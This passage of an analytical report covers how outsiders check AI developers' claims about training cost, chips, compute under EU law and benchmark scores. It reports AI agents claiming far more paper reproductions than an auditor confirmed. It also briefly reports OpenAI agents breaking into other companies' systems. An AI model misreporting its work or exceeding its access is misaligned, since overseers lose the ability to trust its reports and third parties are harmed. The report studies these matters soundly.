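where p is the chance that the method works for them, V is what it would then be worth, R is the value of the credit for reporting the result, and C is the cost of trying. A rival that expects a method to be worth $1 million and gives it an even chance of working will spend up to $500,000, even if it never publishes. An academic for whom V is close to zero can justify only cheap experiments.

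Under this rule, there is little incentive to check claims about cost. Someone who spent $5.6 million repeating V3's final run would get a model they could have downloaded, so V is almost zero and R would have to cover the whole cost. Investors as a group might gain from knowing whether the reported cost is accurate, but each would rather another investor paid to find out.

The rule also explains why few failures become public. A rival that can't get a published method to work has little to gain by saying so, since readers may blame its engineers. It may also prefer to let competitors waste money on the same idea. The lack of published failures is therefore only weak evidence that a method is sound.

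### When AI agents do the work

AI agents could greatly reduce C. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 machine-learning papers from a 2025 conference. For each paper, the researchers chose the cheapest experiment that supported the main claim, and the agent had to reproduce the reported number by running it.

| What the paper's authors had released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
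|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% |

The agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts, at an average cost of $12.21 per attempt, or $66 per success. R1 would have been harder to reproduce than the papers in the last row, because DeepSeek published neither its training code nor its full data. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models because of their cost, so the best agents available would probably do better. They also cite a human researcher who had earlier reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without the authors' code, though these were different papers.

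Cheap attempts at reproduction don't yet expose many false claims, because the agents so often fail to reproduce claims that are presumably true. If an agent can reproduce 15% of true claims and no false ones, a failure lowers a reader's confidence in a claim from 90% to 88%. If the agent could reproduce 90% of true claims, a failure would lower that confidence to 47%. Running the weaker agent many times doesn't fully make up for this, since one missing setting can make every attempt fail. Better agents would therefore raise the probability of detecting false claims more than cheaper agents would.

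The agents' reports also need to be checked, because a careless agent could wrongly report that it had reproduced a false claim. The four agents claimed 128 successes, but a separate AI auditor confirmed only 73 from their logs and outputs. The agent MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, and the auditor confirmed only 10 of its runs. Three human graders mostly agreed with the auditor.

Reliable agents would make small experiments much cheaper to replicate, because they would remove most of the cost of a researcher's time. That time costs far more than the chips at the scale Salunkhe and colleagues used, which was at most 96 GPU-hours per paper, or $192 at their rate of $2 an hour. A conference could then test every paper it accepts. Under the honesty condition, raising the chance of detection from 5% to 50% makes a developer turn down lies up to ten times as profitable as before.

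Agents save much less on large runs, where chips are the main expense. Even if the labour were free, repeating R1-Zero's training would cost about $202,000 in chip time, and V3's final run would cost over $5 million. The agents also did worst on the study's largest experiments, succeeding in one of 48 attempts. They used only 6% of the chip time they were allowed in those attempts, so more chip time alone wouldn't have helped.

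Outsiders can sometimes avoid the expense by testing a method on a smaller model, as the ByteDance team did, but only if the effect appears at that size. DeepSeek failed with its two smaller models, so it recommended that others use sufficiently large ones. That is reasonable advice if the method needs a capable base. But a developer with a false claim could give the same advice and then dismiss every failed replication on a small model, so that only the few rivals who could afford a large one could prove the claim wrong.

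## Which chips trained DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

A replication can't reveal which chips the original developer used, because other teams can repeat a training method on different chips. DeepSeek named the chips and gave the GPU-hours for V3 and later for R1, but it stopped publishing this information with V4, which came out in April 2026.

### What DeepSeek published about V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on V4-Pro and V4-Flash, doesn't give the type or number of training chips, the GPU-hours or the cost for either model. The report runs to more than 50 pages and includes the learning rates, the batch sizes and two methods DeepSeek used to keep training stable. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 32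 trillion tokens.

Only one passage names particular makes of chip. In it, DeepSeek reports testing a faster way of moving data between the parts of a mixture-of-experts model, using both Nvidia GPUs and Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The reported speed-ups are for generating text, so the passage doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used for pre-training. Elsewhere DeepSeek mentions "our GPU cluster", which probably means Nvidia hardware because DeepSeek calls Huawei's chips NPUs, but the phrase doesn't show which generation.

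V4-Pro's parameter and token counts imply about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. But without GPU-hours, nobody can repeat the consistency check that supported V3's figures.

### Why naming the chips became costly

DeepSeek could disclose that it trained V3 on H800s, which are Hopper-generation chips, without admitting to an export violation, because they complied with US export rules. The US bars exports of the next generation, Blackwell, to China unless the seller has a licence. In 2026 it loosened the rules on the H200, the best Hopper chip, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). A Chinese developer that named Blackwell chips would therefore risk an American investigation into where it got them, and might lose its access to them.

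Relying on Nvidia is also awkward for Chinese AI companies within China. Brookings' *Ball game's over* recounts that when the US government agreed in 2025 to let Nvidia sell a weaker chip, the H20, Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy it. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) argues that DeepSeek was expected, more than any other laboratory, to prove that Chinese chips were good enough. In July 2026, after some viral posts, DeepSeek paused a funding round that valued it at $71 billion or more. ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek's $71 Billion Boom Collides With an Awkward Nvidia Question* (2026) comments that publicly admitting heavy reliance on Nvidia would challenge a politically delicate story about Chinese technology.

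DeepSeek was more willing to discuss Huawei. It said in a footnote to the V4 announcement that V4-Pro's price should fall once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume. This again concerned running the model, not training it.

DeepSeek would therefore have lost little by naming Hopper chips, gained praise at home by naming Huawei's, and risked trouble in both countries by naming Blackwells. Because it had been open in the past, its silence was evidence that it had used Blackwells. Suppose a reader had thought there was a 30% chance that DeepSeek used Blackwells, and that it would never have named them but would have named any other chip 80% of the time. Silence should have raised that 30% to 68%. For a developer that names other chips only 10% of the time, the same silence would have raised it to just 32%.

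Many readers drew other conclusions. In April, ChinaTalk judged that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia chips, but thought the company was limited to old Hoppers. In early May, Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026), a survey of 4,000 popular models, noted that DeepSeek was widely reported to have trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, though DeepSeek had not stated this in its documentation. DeepSeek benefited from this confusion without making a false statement. Its silence also looked fairly ordinary, since the survey found that few developers disclose their training hardware.

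### Accusations without evidence

Shortly before DeepSeek was due to release its new model, a senior American official alleged that the company had trained it on Nvidia Blackwell chips. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips, according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation that summer against Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. He said Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip, and had also used GB300s in Thailand.

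Neither official published technical evidence. The government was defending its export controls and had an interest in showing that Chinese developers depended on American chips, so outsiders had reason to want evidence beyond the officials' statements.

The companies said little about which chips they had used. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was building its new model with thousands of chips that smugglers had dismantled abroad and brought into China. DeepSeek didn't respond to a request for comment. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched". Nvidia didn't address whether DeepSeek had used Blackwells at all, which it could have done without smuggling by renting them abroad.

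### How weights can reveal a chip

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a way to infer which chips trained DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 using only their weights, which anyone can download. The study is Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

Before training starts, a program sets the model's weights to random-looking numbers, which it calculates from a starting number called a seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the procedure can reproduce the numbers.

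The chip affects where each number goes, so the same seed produces different arrangements on different chips. A GPU fills many weights at once by dividing the work among threads, each of which draws from its own stream of random numbers. The number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has. In a simplified example, a chip with three threads, A, B and C, fills the first three weights with the first number from each stream and the fourth with A's second number. On a chip with four threads, the fourth weight gets D's first number instead.

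Training then changes the weights, but faint traces of the starting values can survive. DePue recovers these traces and searches for the combination of seed and layout that best reproduces them. The layout shows how many cores the chip has. Among Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300 have 148 cores, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

A faint trace is enough because a model has so many weights. Across a billion weights, a correlation of only 0.002 between the published weights and the reconstructed starting values would be 63 standard deviations above the average expected by chance.

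A large search will also find some matches by luck. DePue's search covered about 6 trillion combinations, and a 7-sigma match happens by chance about once in 800 billion tries, so the search should have produced several. DePue estimates that the strongest chance match would be about 8 sigma. For the six models that matched Blackwell, the strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, which rules out luck.

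### Six models from four laboratories

The table lists five of the six, with Unemployment Labs' estimates of how many chips each training run needed.

| Developer | Latest earlier model matching Hopper | Model matching Blackwell | Chip | Estimated number of chips (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash, April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 (250–4,500) |
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Pro, April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 (750–6,000) |
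| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 (1,000–8,000) |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 (200–2,000) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 (400–6,500) |

The sixth is Kimi K3.1-Pro, from November 2026. It has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more post-training, so it adds little independent evidence. The match for K3 is consistent with Kratsios's claim about GB300s, though the method can't distinguish a GB300 from a GB200. The two V4 models match different chips, which suggests that DeepSeek had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell machine.

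The method doesn't detect Blackwells in every model. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on other kinds of chip, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in that model.

DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and its results matched the developers' accounts every time. That is good but not conclusive evidence, since a method that was wrong one time in nine would still get 24 in a row right about 6% of the time. The most useful of these tests were on models known to have been trained on Blackwell chips, such as Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia says it trained that model partly on GB200s, and the method found the expected 152 cores. For V4-Flash and Kimi K3, DePue also reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips.

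The 24 agreements are also mild evidence that the developers were honest. But they are not a random sample, because a developer with something to hide would probably not have named its chips. According to the study's main table, developers had named their chips for three of the five Hopper models but none of the six Blackwell models.

Other machines could in principle arrange the numbers in the same way, but the only alternative DePue identified is specially configured hardware from Nvidia's rival AMD. DePue ruled it out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the others. AMD's hardware also falls under American export restrictions, so a developer that used it would still have used restricted chips.

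### How many chips, and what they cost

The fingerprint identifies the type of chip but not the number used. DePue estimated the number by applying the six-FLOP rule, dividing by each chip's speed at an assumed utilisation of 35%, and assuming that most of the runs lasted two to three months. The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek reported. But V3 is only one test of the method, and the ranges for the newer models are wide, with the top of V4-Pro's range eight times the bottom.

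At about $70,000 per chip, the largest of these clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million to buy. The per-chip price comes from a press report on a different purchase, and the total isn't the cost of a training run. If V4-Pro was trained on 2,000 to 2,500 chips for two to three months, it used roughly 3 million to 5.5 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of $4 per GPU-hour, double the rate DeepSeek used for V3, the run would cost about $12 million to $22 million. The study therefore provides much less information about DeepSeek's costs than about its chips, neither of which the company has disclosed.

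### From the starting values to the training run

The fingerprint shows which chips generated the initial weights, a step that takes very little time compared with months of training. Developers usually do both on the same machines, so DePue reasonably infers that the training probably ran on Blackwells too, but the fingerprint doesn't prove it.

Kimi K2.7-Code, another Moonshot model, uses weights from the Hopper period, but a small part of it matches a B200 or B300. Moonshot evidently added that part later, on newer hardware. If a developer continued training old weights on Blackwells without adding new weights, the model would still match Hopper, so the method could miss some use of Blackwells.

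DeepSeek could also have created V4's weights on Blackwells and trained them on something else. Huawei's chips are the most interesting possibility, since the Chinese outlet 36Kr, in a report translated by ChinaTalk, blamed V4's delay partly on work to move DeepSeek's training software to them. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how another organisation, a team in Shenzhen, has since post-trained V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C, raising utilisation from 12% to 34%. This shows that such chips can handle post-training the model, but not that DeepSeek used them for pre-training. If DeepSeek had pre-trained V4 on Chinese chips, it would have had strong reason to announce it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out that the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can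 get them.

The weights contain no trace of where the chips were, who owned them or how the developer got access, yet these facts help determine whether anyone broke the law. A Chinese company can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and log in from Shenzhen without anyone exporting a chip to China. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would treat such access as an export, according to Tom's Hardware. The US Commerce Department is investigating whether Chinese firms are using advanced American chips, and it would need shipping records, contracts or witnesses to show that someone broke the law.

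The method can't settle the old argument about which chips trained V3 either, because the H800, H100 and H200 share the same fingerprint. V3 should match Hopper if DeepSeek's account is true, but it would also match if DeepSeek had secretly used H100s, which Nvidia couldn't legally sell to China.

Early coverage mostly accepted the finding. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* called the evidence strong. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, was more careful, stressing that the finding depends on one inferred number, the thread count, and that it concerns access to chips when the weights were created. Other researchers can repeat the search because the weights are public, which makes the study easier to trust than the officials' statements, even though its author once worked for a DeepSeek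 rival.

### How developers can hide their chips now

A developer that has read the study can avoid detection by the next one. It could keep its weights private, but that would hurt a company like DeepSeek, which owes much of its popularity to giving models away. It would be much easier to create the weights' starting values on a Hopper chip or an ordinary processor, then copy them to the Blackwells for training. The developer could also change the software that generates those random values. Neither trick should make the model worse.

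Future matches with Hopper will therefore be weaker evidence that a model was trained on Hoppers. Suppose half of all developers train on Blackwells, the other half train on Hoppers, and the method makes no mistakes. Before anyone knew about the method, a match with Hopper would have almost ruled out Blackwells, at least for a model trained from scratch. If 70% of Blackwell users now disguise their starting values, a model that matches Hopper has a 41% chance of having been trained on Blackwells. A match with Blackwell remains strong evidence, because a Chinese developer has little reason to fake one.

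Publishing the method let anyone repeat the test on models already released, and the developers of those models can't prevent this because other people have copies of the weights. DePue could have caught more developers by keeping the method secret, but outsiders would then have had to trust the results, as they had to trust the officials' claims.

The study also shows why silence can be safer than lying for a developer that releases its weights. If DeepSeek had claimed in April 2026 that it trained V4 on H800s, probably nobody outside the company could have disproved it at the time. Seven months later, the study would have made the claim look false and given readers reason to doubt DeepSeek's other figures, including the $5.6 million for V3. Because DeepSeek named no chip, the study revealed an omission instead. A developer can't know what researchers will later learn to read from its weights,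 so they are more likely to expose a lie about training than it seems on the day of release.

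## Training compute: voluntary silence and compulsory reporting in the EU

Most of the largest developers don't say how much training compute they used when disclosure is voluntary, and DeepSeek didn't for V4. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers to tell the European Commission when a model on the EU market passes 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives developers that must report a reason to arrive at a low number.

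### How the Transparency Index scored compute

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they could disclose, one point each. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest the results. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, though some of the drop reflects new and stricter criteria.

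Nine of the points concern compute. A company earns them by disclosing the compute of the final run, the compute of the whole project including experiments, how long the run took, the type and number of chips, who supplied them, the energy, carbon and water used, and how the company divides its compute among teams.

| Company | Share of the nine compute points |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 44% |
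| AI21 Labs, Meta | 22% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 11% |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0% |

The average score is 26%, but only 12% without IBM and Writer, the only companies to disclose the compute used in their final training run. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each earned only one point, for naming their chip supplier. This reveals little about Amazon and Google, which rent out computing themselves. Wan and colleagues also compared the scores with Epoch AI's compute estimates and found that the models estimated to have used the most compute came from the most secretive developers.

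DeepSeek's score understates what readers could learn about its models at the time. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the score sheet behind the Index, DeepSeek got no point for final-run compute because it had published GPU-hours and not FLOP. Yet readers can calculate V3's FLOP in one line from its parameter and token counts. DeepSeek earned its four points for disclosing how long the run took, which chips it used, who owned them and how GPU-hours were divided between stages of training. It would lose at least three of those points for V4, because it has not disclosed that model's chips, GPU-hours or training time.

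### Why developers stay silent

Missing information explains very little of this silence. Under the Index, a company that doesn't know how much energy its cloud supplier used still earns the point if it says what information it lacks and why. Even so, ten of the 13 companies earned none of the three points for energy, carbon and water.

A better explanation is that disclosure can hurt the developer. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see their investment in compute as a competitive advantage and deliberately keep it private. When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in 2023, it cited both competition and safety. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google have defended some of their gaps in the Index on security grounds. The security argument is weak for a compute total, which would hardly help anyone steal a model. The competitive argument is more convincing, because a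 rival that knows the total can work out how much of a model's improvement came from spending and how much from better methods.

IBM and Writer fit this explanation too, since a rival that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model learns little from their costs. IBM put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, of which $2 million went on the final pre-training run, and Writer put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million. Both companies sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies disclose considerably more than others.

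But the drawbacks of publishing keep developers silent only if silence hurts them less. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold their totals, a customer has no reason to single one of them out. Readers also disagree about whether a high total is good or bad news, so the unraveling that would punish silence doesn't start. AI21 Labs gave a total of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in the 2024 Index and none in 2025, which suggests that it didn't expect customers to mind.

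### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out its reading of the law, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Systemic risk means possible large-scale harm to health, safety, security or society. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and cyberattack. The developer may argue that its model is an exception because the model is much less capable than the best ones, but must supply the evidence.

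The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts. The notice gives this total in FLOP to two significant figures and explains the method. Developers may use any method they honestly believe is accurate to within 30%.

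Developers report their training compute to the Commission's AI Office, which must protect trade secrets, and the public doesn't see the number. This removes most of the competitive objection to disclosure, because a developer can report its total without revealing it to rivals.

A developer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also classify an undeclared model on its own initiative and, in serious cases, order the developer to withdraw it.

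### Why a low figure pays

The extra duties all begin at the threshold and don't grow with compute, so a developer that used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP gains nothing by reporting 4 × 10²⁶. But one that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ can avoid the duties by reporting 9.9 × 10²⁴, and that error is well within the 30% margin. The margin covers only honest estimates, but an outsider would struggle to tell a deliberately low estimate from an honest one. Developers that give their models away have another reason to stay below the threshold, because above it they lose an exemption from some of the law's documentation duties.

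Developers can underreport training compute to the Commission with less risk when the reports are confidential, because investors never see the figure. The Commission can still compare the figure with what the developer has published about its training, but if the developer has published nothing, the Commission has little to check against and a false report is harder to catch.

The maximum fine deters smaller companies less. Suppose that staying below the threshold saves a developer €3 million in testing and paperwork. For a company with a turnover under €500 million, the largest possible fine is €15 million, so a false report saves money on average if the chance of that fine is below 20%. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the largest fine is €300 million, and the chance would have to be below 1%. A ban from the EU market could cost either company far more than the fine.

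The Commission had no power to impose fines under the AI Act until August 2026. That July, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes that the AI Office expects developers to have already checked whether their models count as posing systemic risk. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers and that misleading answers can also lead to a fine.

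The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. This may do more than the Office's staff can to make developers report compute honestly, since many engineers at a developer know roughly how long a training run lasted and how many chips it used.

The Commission had more public concerns than compute that autumn. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, a Commission spokesman said that the law was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). It doesn't appear to have fined anyone over a compute figure by early December.

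### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the threshold

*DeepSeek-V4* gives enough information to show how much can depend on the method of counting. Applying the six-FLOP rule to V4-Pro's active parameters and training tokens gives:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This figure covers only pre-training and is 97% of the threshold. Another 3 × 10²³ FLOP would put V4-Pro over the threshold. Rounding in the two published numbers can't account for that much, since even 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens give only 9.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but several other factors could.

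The six-FLOP rule is approximate, and DeepSeek's engineers counted 13% more compute for V3 than the rule gives. A quarter of that difference would put V4-Pro's pre-training over the threshold. DeepSeek has since made the part of the model that relates tokens to one another more efficient, so the difference may be smaller for V4. The Commission accepts any reasonable method, so DeepSeek could perhaps have arrived at a total on either side of the threshold without making an error.

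Post-training could also make the difference. Generating a token and learning from it takes about 8 FLOP per parameter, so V4-Pro would use 3 × 10²³ FLOP on about 760 billion tokens of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's training involved at most about 210 billion tokens, the total if every answer had reached the length limit, so V4-Pro would have needed at least 3.6 times as many. That is plausible, because DeepSeek trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions, each with its own reinforcement learning.

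It isn't clear whether the compute used to train the specialists counts, and DeepSeek could defend either answer. DeepSeek combined the specialists into the final model by distillation, and the European Commission's exemption for teacher models applies even when the teacher is a version of the same model. Read literally, that exemption covers the specialists' training. But the Commission also says that developers should generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the specialists' training clearly did.

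None of this is evidence that DeepSeek aimed to stay below the threshold. It trained the much smaller V4-Flash on almost as many tokens, even though that model's pre-training reached only a quarter of the threshold, which suggests that DeepSeek chose the amount of text for other reasons, such as how much good text it had. A developer trying to stay below the threshold would also have been unwise to leave a gap of only 3%.

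DeepSeek (2026) also published a model card, a short document describing V4's design, licence, uses and data sources. The card omits training FLOP, GPU-hours, energy use and the number of training tokens, though the token count is in the technical report. These omissions don't show that DeepSeek broke any rule, because the compute total required under EU rules is reported to the Commission rather than in the model card. It isn't publicly known whether DeepSeek has notified the Commission.

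Outsiders can't tell from the published numbers whether V4-Pro crosses the EU's compute threshold. Its pre-training compute is within 3% of the threshold, and the European Commission's guidelines allow even a developer's own honest estimate to be off by up to 30%. The Commission would need DeepSeek's records, and it would still have to decide which of the recorded compute to count.

### What should count

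The Commission's rules and the stricter standard that Casper and colleagues propose differ most in how they treat work done outside the main training run.

| Compute spent on | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training the model | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later discarded | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic data that the developer makes public | Leave out | Count if recent |
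| Training the developer's own teacher models | Leave out | Count |
| Training models that score answers in reinforcement learning | Leave out | Count |
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Count |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Leave out | Leave out |

Synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote, can add a lot to a developer's compute total. Epoch AI, in an essay written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of that model's pre-training compute. Epoch AI calls phi-4 an extreme case, but an eighth of that share would take V4-Pro over the threshold. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and keeps ten, the Commission requires it to count the compute for all 100. But it needn't count data that anyone can download, so a developer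 could lower its total by publishing the data it had made. Casper and colleagues suggest counting any data the same developer released in, for example, the six months before the project began, which would make this harder.

Teacher models can create a much bigger gap. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a large model that it never releases, then 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP training a smaller one to imitate it. Under the Commission's rules, the smaller model is below the threshold before adding the compute the teacher used to generate the training examples. Casper and colleagues' rules would also count the teacher's training, for a total of 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly six times the threshold. Distillation can pass on much of a model's ability with little compute. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.

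There is still a case for leaving out the teacher's compute. If the developer made five small models from the same teacher, the stricter rule would count the full 5 × 10²⁵ towards each of them, however weak it was. A regulator that uses compute to find the most capable models would then waste time on weak ones. Casper and colleagues recognise a related difficulty with near-identical models, and suggest that lawmakers might regulate developers or families of models instead.

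Casper and colleagues would count failed experiments, even though these add little to what a finished model can do, because a developer could otherwise label useful work as exploration, or train several versions, release the best and report only that one. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, for proposing to leave out discarded versions and repeated calculations.

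Epoch AI argues in its essay that even a complete compute total can be a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. If one kind of training improves a model much more per FLOP than another, ranking models by total FLOP can put them in the wrong order of ability.

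The essay therefore recommends research into better measures, more direct testing of models, and rules that apply to whole companies or to particular uses of AI. Google has an interest in this argument because it is subject to regulation based on compute thresholds. But the essay also defends compute as a practical measure, because developers know before training roughly how much they will use and auditors can check it afterwards. Epoch AI's estimates leave out synthetic data, so we can't use them to tell which models would exceed the threshold under a broader count.

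A stricter definition would leave less room for low figures, but any definition will have doubtful cases. Casper and colleagues would therefore also require an itemised report that auditors could inspect, with a reason for every estimate and every omission. A developer that believes its model is below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, so the AI Office may never learn what the developer left out unless it asks. In an itemised report, the developer would have to state that it had excluded, for example, the training of its specialist models, and the AI Office could then overrule that choice without proving that anyone had lied.

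## OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4: benchmark scores tested again

An outsider can check a benchmark score just by running the test again, provided the model and the questions are available, whereas a regulator needs a developer's records to settle how much compute the developer used. In April 2025 outside testers reran benchmarks on OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Both models did much worse than their developers' announcements had suggested, though neither announcement was plainly false.

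### o3's 25% and 10%

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI compiled with more than 60 mathematicians. A specialist typically needs hours to solve one, but a program can check the answer. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, a reasoning model it hadn't yet released, had solved 25.2% of the problems. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said during the announcement that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while answering, so OpenAI had let o3 work on each problem for a long time or attempt it many times.

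OpenAI released o3 the following April. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI ran the released model on FrontierMath and published its result on 18 April. The model solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score, but press reports mostly repeated the 25%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run code and check its work. OpenAI may also have given o3 more computing power per question. It also tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

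The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. At 10%, the released o3 solved about 29 of the 290 problems. Even if the larger set contains the smaller one and the model solved none of the 110 added problems, it would have solved only 16% of the original 180.

A second re-test points to the model and the computing. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. It had tested o3 itself in December, at OpenAI's invitation, and tested the released model in April:

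| Version of o3 | Computing per puzzle | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| December preview | Low | 76% |
| December preview | High | 88% |
| Released model | Low | 41% |
| Released model | Medium | 53% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the released o3 was a different model from the preview tested in December. OpenAI had adapted the released model for chat and products, and customers couldn't buy as much computing per question as the preview had used. OpenAI also said that the preview had trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released model hadn't trained on it directly. So customers got a weaker model even though an independent tester had confirmed the December scores on ARC-AGI.

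The foundation couldn't measure how well the released o3 did at its highest setting because the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, or about 30, so its score on all 100 could have been anything from 30% to 93%. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, quotes a member of the ARC team saying that these attempts used up a budget of more than $50,000.

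Extra computing can raise a score substantially. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and can recognise a correct answer, three attempts raise its chance to 27%. Real models gain less from repetition, because some problems are beyond them and they can't always tell which answer is right. Even so, a score means little unless readers know how much computing went into it.

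OpenAI's smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems when told to use a Python tool, while Epoch AI got 11%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post. Epoch AI again suggested that OpenAI may have used better software, more computing or different problems, but said it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

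Epoch AI's lower scores aren't necessarily right either, because an outside tester's software and limits can make an honest developer look as if it had exaggerated. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its token limit per problem tenfold because newer models kept running out. It also marks a problem as wrong if the developer's servers repeatedly fail to return an answer, which happened on 10 of 290 problems for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

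OpenAI's 25% applied only to the model and settings OpenAI used, and was probably accurate for those. Nobody outside the company could confirm it, because Epoch AI took no part in the December test and OpenAI never released that version of o3.

### Who had the answers

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath. The public learned this only on the day of the o3 announcement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised after a contractor for the group complained on the forum LessWrong.

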